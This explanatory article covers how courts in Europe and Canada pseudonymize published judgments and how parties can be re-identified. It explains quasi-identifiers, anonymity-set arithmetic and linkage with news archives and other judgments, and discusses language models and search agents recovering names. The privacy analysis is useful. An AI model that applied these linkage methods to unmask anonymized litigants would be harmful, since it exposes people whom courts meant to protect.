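# Re-identification of parties in anonymized court decisions by language models

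## What does a court remove from a judgment, and how can a name be recovered?

A pseudonymized judgment is a published court decision that replaces the names of the people involved with initials, letters, roles or invented names but keeps the facts of the case. Courts usually call such a text "anonymized". Re-identification means working out which real person the text is about. A reader can do this by hand, one case at a time, by taking facts the court left in, such as an occupation, a town or the date of an accident, and looking for them in a newspaper article, a public register or another judgment that also gives the name. More recently, researchers have asked whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it too, and for how many cases.

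### Why courts publish, and whom they hide

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires courts to pronounce their judgments publicly. In *Pretto and Others v. Italy* (1983), the European Court of Human Rights explained that publicity protects litigants against justice administered without public scrutiny. The Council of Europe's *Publication of Judicial Decisions* (2023) adds more practical purposes. Readers can check whether judges in different regions answer the same legal question in the same way, and where courts follow earlier decisions as precedent, lawyers need to read those decisions to know the law.

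None of this obviously requires the litigant's name. The case may depend on her illness, her debts or her conviction, and anyone who searches her name may find the judgment once it is online. *Online Publication of Court Decisions in Europe* (van Opijnen, Peruginelli and colleagues, 2017) found that courts in the great majority of EU member states remove personal data from the decisions they publish. The exceptions included countries with a common-law tradition, where the principle of open courts favors naming the parties. Canada, which shares that tradition, also uses publication bans, which are statutory rules or court orders that forbid publishing information that could identify a protected person.

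Besides the parties, a judgment may mention lawyers, judges, witnesses, and experts such as the doctor who examined an injured claimant. Custody rulings also describe children, and criminal judgments describe victims. Some courts hide the names of companies too, to protect business secrets or reputations. Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023), in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, catalogued 484 hidden items in 50 German decisions, which they had picked for variety. Names of people made up 37% of the items, and names of companies and other legal entities about a fifth. Streets, cities and countries made up another fifth, and the rest were mostly authorities, dates, web addresses and ID numbers.

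Inforrm (2023), a media-law blog, describes guidelines under which the Court of Justice of the European Union replaced the names of individuals in preliminary rulings (its answers to questions from national courts) with two letters that were not their initials, but continued to name companies. The choice of whom to name also affects the people whose names are removed, because each named person narrows the search for them. For example, calling a child "X" does little to hide the child's identity if the judgment gives the father's full name.

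### Which details give a person away

In data-protection law "anonymized" has a stricter meaning than in a courthouse. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, information is anonymous only if the person is no longer identifiable, and how much effort a searcher must spend before that is true is a legal question of its own. Pseudonymized information still leads back to the person for anyone who has some additional information, which its holder must keep separately. A court that swaps a name for a letter normally keeps the original file, so a key exists. An outsider may not need the key, though, if a newspaper archive will do instead. The Council of Europe concedes that truly irreversible anonymization may be impossible. Judges should always be aware, according to CEPEJ's *Guidelines for the Online Publication of Judicial Decisions* (2024), that readers are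 still likely to identify people after the deletions. (CEPEJ is the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice.)

A direct identifier, such as a full name or home address, singles out a person by itself. A quasi-identifier can do so only in combination with other details. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) lists nationality, employer, number of convictions and places visited among its examples of quasi-identifiers, and sets no limit on the possible types. In the standard example, gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63% and 87% of the US population. The benchmark consists of 1,268 European Court of Human Rights judgments in which annotators marked both kinds of identifier.

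Whether a detail identifies someone depends on what the reader can look up. Deuber and colleagues give the example of an unnamed athlete who came fifth at a particular tournament, whom a reader could identify from the results table.

Deleting names is therefore only part of anonymizing a judgment. Pilán and colleagues use "anonymization" only for edits that also deal with the quasi-identifiers, and call the removal of names alone "de-identification". *RAT-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for anonymization software, is based on the same idea and measures the risk of re-identification that remains after the edit.

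Courts cannot simply delete the quasi-identifiers as well. Deuber and colleagues note that a malpractice ruling may depend on whether the doctor was a specialist in a particular field. A reader who does not know the field cannot follow such a ruling. *Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision* (2022) states that the wording of legal texts must also generally stay as it is, apart from personal identifiers.

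### Five ways to replace a name

Take an invented sentence about an invented woman in an invented town. The table shows what five common techniques do to it.

| Technique | What the reader sees | What survives of the name |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Ingrid Vale, 52, a vet in Tarnbridge, sued the clinic that had dismissed her. | Everything |
| Real initials | I. V., 52, a vet in Tarnbridge, sued the clinic… | The first letter of each name |
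| Neutral letters | A. B., 52, a vet in Tarnbridge, sued the clinic… | At most, the number of names |
| Role | The claimant, 52, a vet in Tarnbridge, sued the clinic… | Nothing, though her position in the case is clear |
| Blank | […], 52, a vet in Tarnbridge, sued the clinic… | Nothing, unless the gap matches the name's length |
| Invented name | Karin Holt, 52, a vet in Tarnbridge, sued the clinic… | Nothing certain, perhaps her sex or apparent origin |

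Among replacements for a name, real initials reveal the most about it. If all 676 pairs of letters were equally common, which they are not, "I. V." would narrow a list of 20,000 women to about 30. CEPEJ therefore prefers random initials or labels such as "Witness #2". Readers cannot tell from the letters alone whether initials are real or random. Deuber and colleagues, who had no access to the unedited decisions, often had to infer whether an "X" in a street name was its real first letter or a neutral placeholder.

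A judge may write "the claimant" from the first draft, or an editor may later replace a name with a role such as "Company1". Both keep the text readable. Van Opijnen and colleagues found that blacking everything out makes a judgment nearly illegible, because the reader loses track of who did what to whom. A careless blank can also reveal information about the name. For example, a row of dots that follows the shape of "New York City" still shows three words and their lengths. Invented names are the easiest to read, but a reader cannot tell which names are false, and a false name may belong to a real person.

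In every row of the table the claimant remains a 52-year-old vet in Tarnbridge.

### Linkage and the anonymity set

A text's anonymity set is everyone who fits all the details the text reveals. Re-identification succeeds when only one person is left in the set. The term comes from research on anonymous messaging, where Pfitzmann and Hansen's *Anon Terminology v0.17* defines anonymity as being "not identifiable within a set of subjects".

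Suppose Tarnbridge has 40,000 inhabitants. Half are women, which leaves 20,000. One in 80 of those is aged 52, which leaves 250. One person in 2,000 is a vet, so the expected number of 52-year-old female vets is

40,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/2,000 = 0.125.

The figure of an eighth of a person is below one, even though the claimant exists, because it is the number of matches expected in a town of this size before anyone has read the judgment. A reader of the judgment knows that there is at least one such woman, so the remaining question is whether there is another. The town has about 249 other women of her age, each with a 1,999 in 2,000 chance of not being a vet. The chance that none of them is a vet is 0.9995^249, or about 88%, so she is probably the only match.

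The multiplication treats the traits as independent, but the share of people who are vets varies with age and sex. Children are not vets, so if 1 in 2,000 holds for the whole population, the rate among working adults must be higher. At 1 in 1,000, the chance that she has no double drops to 78%. If Tarnbridge has a veterinary school and 1 in 50 women of her age teaches or practises there, she has about five doubles and is fairly safe. If instead few women of her generation became vets, she is easier to find than the multiplication implies.

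The Supreme Court of California dealt with this mistake in *People v. Collins* (1968). A prosecutor had multiplied guessed frequencies for six traits of a couple seen leaving a robbery, including a partly yellow car, a ponytail, a beard and a moustache, and told the jury that one couple in 12 million would fit. Nobody had shown that the guesses were right or that the traits were independent, and many men with beards also have moustaches. The judges calculated that even if the prosecutor's figure was right, there was a chance of over 40% that a second couple matched. A very rare description can still fit two people if the pool of candidates is large enough.

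Even though the claimant is the only match, finding her name takes linkage, which means matching details in the judgment with details in a source that names her. That source could be an old copy of the clinic's staff page or a local newspaper's item about the dismissal. An attacker's background knowledge is everything the attacker can draw on, from news archives and other judgments to personal acquaintance. The Council of Europe describes two real routes. In a defamation case, a Lithuanian court reduced the parties to initials but quoted the offending sentence word for word, so anyone who searched for it on Google found the press article, which included the names. Elsewhere, the published decision can be matched with an archived schedule of hearings, which often lists the parties.

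An attacker's background knowledge also tends to grow. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that it is usually unreasonable to assume an attacker forgets anything, and a judgment that was safe when published stays online as new articles and registers appear. Data-protection practitioners check how safe a text is at a given time with a motivated intruder test, in which a reasonably competent person without special knowledge tries to identify someone using only public sources.

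### Practical obscurity, and what a language model changes

Most litigants have been protected because nobody would bother to identify them. American law calls this "practical obscurity", and it goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A television correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the "rap sheet", or criminal-history summary, of a man whose family company a state commission had linked to organized crime. The requesters argued that he had almost no privacy left to lose, because arrests and convictions are public events. The justices disagreed, seeing a "vast difference" between records that somebody might find after searching courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The term "practical obscurity" came from the government,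 but Schulz's encyclopedia entry, *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, credits the decision with bringing the idea into freedom-of-information law.

The rap sheet named the man, and his privacy depended on the underlying records being scattered. A pseudonymized judgment tells the story without the name, which is recorded elsewhere, and nobody has yet connected the two. The U.S. Supreme Court also discussed this situation, citing an earlier dispute over disciplinary summaries that the Air Force Academy had posted on 40 noticeboards, usually without names. The Court observed that readers, most obviously former classmates, can often identify the subjects of such summaries from the other details.

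A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, which enables it to answer questions about a document that a user gives it. It may produce a litigant's name from memory if its training text included a news report about the case. With retrieval, another program first fetches relevant documents, such as newspaper articles from the month of the dismissal, and gives them to the model along with the question. A web-search agent is a language model that runs its own searches, reads the results and chooses what to look up next, so it could use the judgment to find the clinic and then the clinic's staff page without help. Language models can also remove names from texts, and *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) treats their use for both removing and recovering names as a central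 theme of current research.

Two numbers describe how well such a system does. Imagine that someone runs one on 200 judgments. It offers a name in 50 cases, declines in the other 150, and 45 of its names are right. Its precision, the share of its answers that are correct, is 90%. Its recall, the share of all cases in which it finds the right person, is 22.5%. A system that guesses every time may find more litigants and will also accuse more strangers. (For software that anonymizes, recall means the share of identifying passages that the software finds.)

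*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) concludes that practical obscurity "no longer holds" for pseudonymous online accounts, because models can use the same clues as a skilled investigator with far less labour. Its evidence comes from forum profiles and interview transcripts. A forum user may leave years of unguarded comments, whereas a judgment is a single document already edited to conceal identities. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) reports that even the best models tested had little success at re-identifying parties in real Swiss judgments, but those models are now several generations old.

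## What must European courts remove before publishing?

Europe has no common list of details that a court must remove from a judgment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Anonymity of the parties on the publication of court decisions* (2017) compared the higher courts of the EU's then 28 member states. In 11 of them, including Germany and the Netherlands, every court hid the parties' identities as a rule. In 12 others, including France, only some courts did so, or only in some kinds of case. Courts in Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Malta and the United Kingdom normally published the names.

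In 23 of the 28 countries, masking (removing or replacing a detail) covered more than names, including details like addresses and dates. Eight countries also barred courts from masking so much that readers could no longer make sense of the decision. Names are easier to handle than details such as occupation and town, which someone has to decide whether to mask. The rules differ a good deal on who makes that decision.

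| Court | Private individuals | Companies | Lawyers and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice, preliminary rulings | Random initials | Named | Named |
| EU General Court, direct actions | Named, unless the court agrees to omit the name | Named, unless there are legitimate reasons to omit the name | Named |
| European Court of Human Rights | Applicants named, unless the court grants anonymity | Named | Named |
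| France, online publication | No names | Usually named | Named, with exceptions for judges at risk |
| Germany | Initials, letters or roles, depending on the court | Often hidden | Lawyers often hidden, no common rule for judges |
| Netherlands (as of 2017) | Roles such as "applicant" | Named, except in fields such as tax | Lawyers usually named |
| Switzerland, Federal Supreme Court | Letters | Often hidden | Named |
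| England and Wales | Named, with exceptions | Named | Named |

### Luxembourg: initials for people, invented names for cases

The EU has two courts in Luxembourg. The Court of Justice gives preliminary rulings and hears appeals, while the General Court mostly hears direct actions, in which a person or company sues an EU institution. Before July 2018, the Court of Justice replaced names with initials only in sensitive cases, such as those of children or asylum seekers, according to Oliver (2023), a law professor in Brussels. Oliver would like the court to return to that practice.

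In a 2018 press release, *À partir du 1er juillet 2018, les affaires préjudicielles*, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced that from 1 July it would replace individuals' names with initials in everything it published about a preliminary ruling, and delete any further detail likely to identify them. It cited the new GDPR and the spread of search tools. A later notice, *The protection of personal data in connection with publications*, words the second commitment more narrowly, saying the Court will neutralize additional information only "where this proves to be necessary".

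Courts leave company names in published decisions, so a case between a customer and a bank is normally named after the bank, and anyone looking for the customer knows where to start.

When a case involved only individuals, the Court of Justice of the European Union at first named it after two false initials. Pairs of letters soon run out, so the Court added a few words in brackets to tell cases apart, but lawyers found the results hard to remember. Since 1 January 2023, a computer program has supplied an invented name instead (the Court's *Anonymised references for preliminary rulings lodged from 1 January 2023*, 2023). The program cuts words into syllables and recombines them at random, with a separate version for each official EU language. The invented name applies only to the case, and the people in the text still have random initials.

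The General Court kept the older practice for longer. In 2024 it took over preliminary rulings in six fields, including value added tax, customs and compensation for delayed passengers, and in those cases it too now uses random initials. But it still names people by default in direct actions. Under *Omission of data vis-à-vis the public in judicial proceedings* (General Court of the European Union, 2024), a party's lawyer can apply to have a person's name or other personal data left out. A company can also apply, but it must give legitimate reasons, such as a trade secret.

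If a national court has already masked a party, both Luxembourg courts respect that. Otherwise the party should apply before the notice of the case appears in the EU's Official Journal, because the Court of Justice warns that masking after that date will probably have no practical effect. Requests about the Court of Justice's publications go to its Registrar, who has two months to decide. If the Registrar doesn't reply in that time, the request counts as refused. After a refusal, the person has two months to complain to an internal committee. The committee has four months to answer, and if it doesn't, the complaint also counts as refused.

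A litigant can also ask to appear under her own name. Oliver thinks this option is of little use in practice, because a litigant who has never dealt with the Court will assume that it uses the same name for her as the national court did, and will find out too late that it does not.

The Court of Justice seems content with its policy on anonymity. It requested changes to its rules in March 2026, and the explanatory statement in the Council of the European Union's *Draft amendments to the Rules of Procedure of the Court of Justice* (2026) lists no change to the rule on anonymity. The statement covers matters such as languages, the minutes of hearings and the signatures of departing judges.

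In *Epilogue*, Bobek (2025), a Czech judge and former Advocate General (one of the Court's legal advisers), describes the policy's drawbacks. The Court now tells national judges to leave identifying facts out of the questions they send, so some quasi-identifiers disappear before the case arrives. Bobek objects that a single background fact can change how a judge sees a case, and that a ruling with few facts works like legislation, since nobody can tell which later cases differ from it. He also worries that judges will mix up the many cases named with initials such as AB and XZ. His argument is about the quality of rulings, but it also explains why few courts want to mask facts as thoroughly as they mask names.

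### Strasbourg: named unless the applicant objects

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. Under its practice direction *Requests for anonymity* (2010), case documents are public unless the court makes an exception, and judgments usually go into HUDOC, its online database. An applicant who wants anonymity under Rule 47 of the Rules of Court should ask on the application form or soon afterwards, giving reasons and describing the harm that publication could do.

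The practice direction also has a procedure for cases that went online before 2010. The applicant must explain why she did not ask at the time, and the court's President considers how much publicity the judgment has already had. If the President agrees, the court can delete the personal data or take the judgment off its website.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (September 2025) still require anyone who wants documents in the file kept confidential to give reasons. A German litigant whose own courts replaced her name with a letter will therefore appear under her full name in Strasbourg unless she or her lawyer asks for anonymity.

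### France: names always, other details on risk

A 2016 French law opened judgments to free online publication, and a 2019 law set what courts must remove from them. According to the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), courts always remove the names of parties and third parties but leave in those of judges and clerks. If publication would still threaten the safety or privacy of someone in the text, or of people close to them, the court must also remove anything else that identifies them.

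*Décret n° 2020-797 du 29 juin 2020* (Journal officiel, 2020) assigns that assessment to the judge who made the decision, or who presided over the panel, when the person at risk is a party or third party, and to the president of the court when the person is a judge or clerk. Anyone with an interest can ask for more or less masking at any time after that. In civil and criminal cases, the request goes to a designated judge at the Cour de cassation, the highest court for such cases, and the person who made it has two months to appeal the answer. The Conseil d'État runs a similar procedure for the administrative courts.

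*Numérisation et anonymisation des arrêts* (2025), by AHJUCAF, an association of French-speaking supreme courts, describes how judges use this discretion. In every kind of case, courts mostly remove addresses and identification numbers. In the most sensitive cases, they often also remove company names or the dates of births, marriages and deaths. If the hearing was private, they usually publish only the ruling, without the reasons. They leave lawyers' names in. Towns and occupations are not on the list, so they remain unless a judge decides to remove them.

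The 2025 report, by a working group led by the retired judge Daniel Ludet, proposed removing much more. Because the group saw a growing risk of re-identification, it wanted courts to remove addresses, towns and company names automatically. Almost all its members also wanted to hide the names of judges, clerks and lawyers, after a wave of online threats against judges. Legal publishers and other professional users could have bought fuller versions of the decisions under contract.

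One of these ideas has since reached parliament in Article 10 of a criminal-justice bill, which would have hidden the names of all judges, prosecutors and clerks in decisions published as open data. The National Assembly adopted *Amendement n° 26* (K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues, 2026), dated 23 June 2026, which proposed deleting the article.

### Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland

No statute spells out German courts' duty to publish their decisions. Judges derived it from the constitutional principles of democracy and the rule of law, as Deuber and colleagues explain. No single statute settles what to mask or how. Some courts have written their own guidelines, others have none, and one decision may use several techniques. Staff often anonymize decisions by hand, though several German states are developing AI tools to help them, as Stephanie Evert, a computational linguist, told heise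 online in *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*.

Bobek notes that higher courts in Germany and Austria have referred to parties by role or initials for over a century, and traces the habit to the secrecy of court proceedings in the 19th century. A 2017 comparison by the Court of Justice of the European Union lists Germany and Croatia as the only countries where courts masked the names of the parties' lawyers as well as those of witnesses. German courts were less strict in trademark and competition cases. There is no national procedure for requesting more masking, so a litigant who wants it has to ask the court that decided her case.

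In 2017, Dutch courts masked names by default and used neutral terms such as "applicant" instead. They also removed details like addresses and dates if the decision remained understandable without them. They left company names in, except in certain fields such as tax.

Article 27 of the Federal Supreme Court Act generally requires Switzerland's highest court to publish its decisions in anonymized form. The court has anonymized both people and companies, including drug makers that challenged prices set by the Federal Office of Public Health. Deuber and colleagues describe how Vokinger and Mühlematter recovered the names of these companies and their drugs by comparing details left in the decisions with official data from the same office.

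### England and Wales: the exception needs an order

In England and Wales, litigants' names are part of the public record, and hiding them requires a specific legal rule or a judge's order. The 2017 comparison lists children, victims of sexual offences and asylum seekers among those whom UK courts protect, and describes judges' discretion as very broad. A January 2019 addendum found no noteworthy change after the GDPR took effect. Some replacements for names still reveal personal information, as when UK courts referred to an asylum seeker by initials and country of origin, which they sometimes did.

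In *PMC v Cwm Taf Morgannwg University Health Board* (2025), a case about a child injured at birth, the Court of Appeal set out how judges should handle requests for anonymity from vulnerable claimants in civil cases. Solicitors Journal's *Has the Court of Appeal redrawn the line* calls the new framework welcome. Its summary of the case uses the letters "PMC" but gives the child's year of birth and medical condition, and the case title names the health board.

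Asking for anonymity can also attract attention. In *ARTG8506*, a page of its manual, the UK tax authority HMRC explains that a taxpayer can ask the tax tribunal to prohibit publication of identifying information or to hold the hearing in private. Since December 2024, HMRC has undertaken to consider in every case whether the Press Association, a news agency, should receive a copy of the request. HMRC's lawyers first weigh the competing interests and may decide against sharing it.

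### One case, several versions

A dispute may pass through three or four courts, each with its own anonymization practices, and a detail stays hidden only if all of them remove it.

Take the invented vet from Tarnbridge again, and suppose that her country has 10,000 vets, half of them women, and that one vet in 40 is 52 years old. The first court calls her "A. B., a vet aged 52" and removes the town. That description fits

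10,000 × 1/2 × 1/40 = 125

women. The appeal court removes her age but leaves the town, and writes "the claimant, a vet in Tarnbridge", who "lost her job". Tarnbridge has 20 vets, so about ten women fit. Neither text singles her out. But appeal judgments usually give the date and case number of the decision under appeal, and a reader who puts the two side by side is looking for a 52-year-old among ten women. The chance that none of the other nine is also 52 is 0.975^9, or about 80%. If the court's press office then mentions that the clinic treats horses, perhaps two or three of the ten are left.

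Preliminary rulings are especially exposed to this kind of linkage, because the same dispute comes before both the Court of Justice in Luxembourg and a national court. The Luxembourg judgment states which national court sent the questions and when. According to the 2017 comparison, supreme courts in 21 member states published such requests online, and those in 12 of these states did not mask them systematically. Oliver points out that the Court of Justice cannot make national courts follow its practice. For example, its 2018 ruling on whether Ireland should surrender a suspect to Poland is called *LM*, but the Irish judgments carry the man's real surname.

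The parties' own documents are a newer source of identifying details. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes the written observations in preliminary-ruling cases closed after 1 September 2024, unless the author objects within three months of the end of the case (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). The Court has told the parties to leave identifying details out. Bobek expects some to remain, and the Court would then have to either censor other people's documents or publish them with those details. Objections have limited the exposure so far. At least one party objected in most of the early cases, according to figures Bobek cites, though the sample is small.

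A French court can release two versions of the same civil judgment. The online version has no names. Under the 2020 decree, a member of the public can also ask the clerk for a copy of a precisely identified decision, and the clerk masks people's identities in that copy only if disclosure would threaten someone's safety or privacy, or if a judge has already ordered extra masking. Anyone who has read the online version can identify the decision precisely enough to request it. In criminal cases, a prosecutor can refuse the copy if the request appears intended to harm someone.

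A litigant may also ask for anonymity too late. The Court of Justice can replace a name with initials on appeal from the General Court, but if the litigant did not ask for anonymity in the General Court, that court's judgment already includes the name.

People outside the courts can also reveal a party's name. The British businessman Philip Green had obtained an injunction that kept him anonymous in press reports, but he was then named in Parliament. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Parliament should have had rules to prevent this. 1 Crown Office Row's *ECHR claim brought by Philip Green dismissed* (2025), a notice from the chambers of the government's barrister, reports that he lost in April 2025 because the court left it to Parliament to regulate its own procedure.

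## What do Canadian courts publish, and whom do they shield?

Canadian courts publish most judgments with the parties' full names. As in England and Wales, a litigant who wants to stay anonymous needs a statute or a judge's order. Other litigants get weaker protection from Canada's main free database, which keeps its judgments out of Google and forbids users to copy them in bulk. A litigant's neighbours are therefore unlikely to come across her case by accident, but anyone who searches the database for her name will still find it.

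### The open court principle

Under the open court principle, anyone may attend a hearing, read the court file and report on both. Canadian judges treat this as part of the constitutional right to freedom of expression. *Promoting Privacy, Fairness, and the Open Court Principle* (Khan and Rehaag, 2022) cites *Attorney General (Nova Scotia) v. MacIntyre*, a 1982 ruling in which the Supreme Court of Canada presumed public access to court records at every stage of a case and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to deny access.

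Under the principle, a name is part of the file like anything else, so a party who wants her name removed has to justify the removal.

Judges account to the public mainly through their written decisions. In 2005 the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, concluded that all judgments should be published online, as Eltis reports in *"De-anonymization" and "Re-anonymization"*. Quebec law requires the province's tribunals to send their reasoned decisions to a public legal publisher, SOQUIJ.

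The rest of the file is harder to get. At the time of the Federal Court's 2020 strategic plan, people outside a case who wanted to read its documents had to visit a registry office and pay 40 cents a page for copies. Many other courts first ask readers who they are and why they want the documents. Some cases leave almost nothing to read. For example, a Federal Court judge who refuses to hear a refugee's challenge typically gives no reasons.

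### The test for hiding a name

The current test for limiting court openness comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021). Barry and Honey Sherman, a wealthy Toronto couple, died in December 2017, and police say they were murdered. Their estate trustees obtained orders sealing the files that showed who would inherit, arguing that the heirs needed privacy and protection. A journalist and the *Toronto Star* challenged the orders and won.

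A person who wants a court to limit openness must show that

1. openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest,
2. the order is necessary to prevent that risk, because reasonable alternatives would not prevent it, and
3. the benefits of the order outweigh its negative effects.

The trustees failed at the first step, according to Farris (2021), the law firm that acted for a coalition of media organizations in the case. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that privacy can be an important public interest, but only where a person's dignity is at risk, and embarrassment is not enough. The information must "strike at the biographical core of the individual", and the judges cited examples from earlier cases, including stigmatized illnesses, sexual orientation and having suffered a sexual assault. They found that a list of heirs was not sensitive enough and saw no serious risk to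 anyone's safety.

An earlier request for anonymity, in the Federal Court's *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), shows how the steps work. A Calgary man was suing a website that had republished a ruling about his dispute with a former employer. He told the judge that he and his family in Romania had received verbal threats because of his complaint. He also worried that a new judgment would draw attention to his personal information again. The judge replaced the man's name with initials, finding that this struck "an appropriate balance".

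Under the 2021 test, the man's worry about attention would probably fail. Having a quarrel with an employer online is unpleasant, but it rarely exposes anyone's biographical core. The threats are a better argument, because physical safety is an important public interest, though a judge would want to know how serious they were. At the second step, using initials in the online judgment is about the mildest order available, and the website's owner still received court papers with the full name. But the people making the threats already knew who he was, so initials could protect him only from others who might join in. At the third step, the public's loss is small, because it loses a name and keeps all of the reasoning. He would probably still win, but less easily than in 2017.

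### People whom the law protects without this test, or with an easier one

For some groups, legislators have decided in advance that openness should give way.

| Rule | Whom it protects | How the protection starts |
|---|---|---|
| Youth Criminal Justice Act, s. 110 | Young people accused or convicted of crimes | Automatically, with exceptions such as adult sentences |
| Youth Criminal Justice Act, s. 111 | Children and young people who are victims of or witnesses to a young person's offence | Automatically |
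| Criminal Code, s. 486.4 | Victims and witnesses in sexual cases, and victims under 18 of other crimes | By order, which the judge must make if the victim asks |
| Criminal Code, s. 486.5 | Other victims and witnesses, and in cases such as organized crime also people like jurors | By order, if the judge thinks it serves the proper administration of justice |
| Ontario's Child, Youth and Family Services Act, s. 87 | Children in child-protection cases, their parents, foster parents and relatives | Automatically |
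| Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure, arts. 15–16 | Parties and children in family cases | Automatically |
| Federal Court immigration rules, rule 8.1 | Parties who ask, such as refugee claimants | By order |

Other provinces have their own child-protection rules. In *A.B. v. Bragg* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada let a teenage victim of online bullying sue under her initials, although no statute protected her identity.

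A publication ban covers more than names. A newspaper can break a ban protecting a girl by printing her school and her stepfather's occupation, even if it leaves out her name. If the accused is her father, the court will usually reduce his name to initials too.

A publication ban also applies to everyone, whereas a European court's decision to mask a name generally governs only what that court publishes. The Ontario Court of Appeal puts a warning at the top of affected judgments stating which section applies, and breaching a ban under section 486.4 or 486.5 is an offence. But a ban does not by itself close the courtroom, so members of the public who attend may hear the victim's name. Since 2023, victims have had a clearer procedure for asking a court to lift a ban.

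Quebec's family cases come closest to the European approach. First-instance hearings are normally private, and the published judgments have titles such as "Droit de la famille" ("family law") followed by a number. They replace the parties' names with initials or other letters but still include the facts about the marriage, the money and the children.

A publisher may hide a name that the court left in. Slaw's *CanLII and Parties' Names* (2007) describes how CanLII, the main free database, replaced the names of people suing over sexual assaults with initials, even where the judge's reasons gave them in full. The writer complained that lawyers would miss these cases because the same judgment now had two titles. A reader could also recover the names by comparing CanLII's copy with another publisher's.

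### Refugees lose their anonymity on the way to court

The Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that decides refugee claims, hears them in private and removes claimants' names from the decisions it publishes. If the Board rejects a claim, the claimant can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. The Federal Court is an open court, so its judgment normally includes the claimant's name in the title and an account of what they fled in the text.

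Between 2018 and 2021 the Federal Court consulted lawyers and others about putting its files online, a process Khan and Rehaag use as a case study. The Canadian Association of Refugee Lawyers wanted claimants to be able to request anonymity in the first document they file. One judge agreed but opposed blanket anonymity. The chief justice warned that the open court principle could be at risk if a high percentage of decisions became anonymous. Since 2021 the Court's immigration rules have let people request anonymity when they apply for review. An anonymity order covers the documents that the Court itself prepares for the public.

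The Canadian Bar Association wanted stricter limits on access to the files. Readers would have to register with identification, pay a fee, and get the Court's permission to see affidavits and evidence in immigration cases, partly because a foreign government or a claimant's persecutors might try to read them. Search engines and bulk-search software would have no access. On the Court's own website, people could search by a party's name or a file number but not by words or phrases. This last limit would do little for a claimant whose enemies know her name, but it would help one whose name is hidden, because someone trying to identify her has only the facts to search with.

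The Canadian Media Lawyers Association objected to nearly all of this. It argued that charging fees to discourage readers defeats the purpose of open courts, and that readers should not bear the burden of explaining why they want access.

Khan and Rehaag reject both positions. They accept that the privacy risks for refugees are serious, but argue that limits on access mostly hurt the weaker side, because the government is a party to every case and already has far more information than any claimant's lawyer. They also think "practical obscurity" is a poor safeguard, and point out that the existing restrictions themselves invade privacy. A person can watch a hearing without giving her name, but in many courts she must identify herself to read the file afterwards. The British Columbia Court of Appeal takes a different view, and in *R v Moazami* (2020) it upheld its own access policy as a legitimate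 way of supervising court records.

### How CanLII keeps judgments out of Google

CanLII, the Canadian Legal Information Institute, is a non-profit that Canada's law societies set up in 2001 and fund through a levy on lawyers. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (Wallace and Rehaag, 2025) puts CanLII's collection at over three million documents. CanLII is the only free online source of decisions from many courts and tribunals.

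CanLII's terms of use forbid search engines from indexing its documents without its consent. Most Canadian courts and tribunals have a similar rule for their own websites, and all of them follow a model policy that the Canadian Judicial Council's technology committee posted in 2005. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Website that generates revenue by republishing Canadian court decisions* (2015) quotes the committee's reasons, which are that people will find judgments indexed by Google when they were not looking for court records, and that Google may keep a copy after a court has withdrawn the judgment.

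The terms also forbid bulk copying. *Legality of Data Scraping Using AI Revisiting In Canada*, a note by the law firm Torkin Manes, quotes a clause against "bulk or systematic downloading" that covers both programs and people hired to download documents by hand. Lexum, CanLII's technology company, enforces similar limits on the websites it runs for courts. *Comments on the New CJC Guidelines on Bulk Access to Court Information*, a joint CanLII and Lexum post by Beauchamp-Tremblay, Lemyre and colleagues (2021), says that heavy users sometimes have to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop programs). It describes indexing by search engines as the most important risk in putting legal information on the open web.

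These limits make people less likely to come across a decision by accident, but anyone looking for a case can search the full text of decisions on CanLII.

### Globe24h

In July 2013, Globe24h.com began republishing Canadian judgments and letting Google index them. Its owner, Sebastian Radulescu, ran it from Constanța, Romania. CanLII had noticed bulk downloading from a Romanian internet provider in late 2012 and blocked all of the provider's customers. The block came too late, and CanLII's chief editor later worked out that Globe24h's decisions had come from CanLII.

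People started finding their divorces, bankruptcies and illnesses in ordinary search results. One mother told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the first result for her daughter's name was a judgment describing the daughter as a sex worker. The daughter had only been a witness in the case. Another complainant feared that the site had made his pardon worthless.

Globe24h offered to remove a name within 72 hours for 19 euros. Free removal could take 180 days, and at one point it required sending a letter to Romania with a copy of an identity document. Some people paid, then found another version of the same decision still online and were asked to pay again to remove it. By April 2016, the Privacy Commissioner had received 49 complaints and CanLII more than 150.

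Radulescu also ignored a publication ban. In January 2014, CanLII's chief editor told him that a court had ordered anonymity for the parties in one of the decisions he had posted. The reply explained how to request removal and what it would cost. According to the Federal Court, the decision was still on the site in its original form in May 2016.

Radulescu argued that he was doing journalism with public documents. He also argued that courts that want privacy should anonymize judgments before publishing them, as Romania's court portal did, instead of publishing names and hoping nobody would make them easy to find. This second argument was self-serving, since he charged for removals, but most of the EU handles the problem the way he described.

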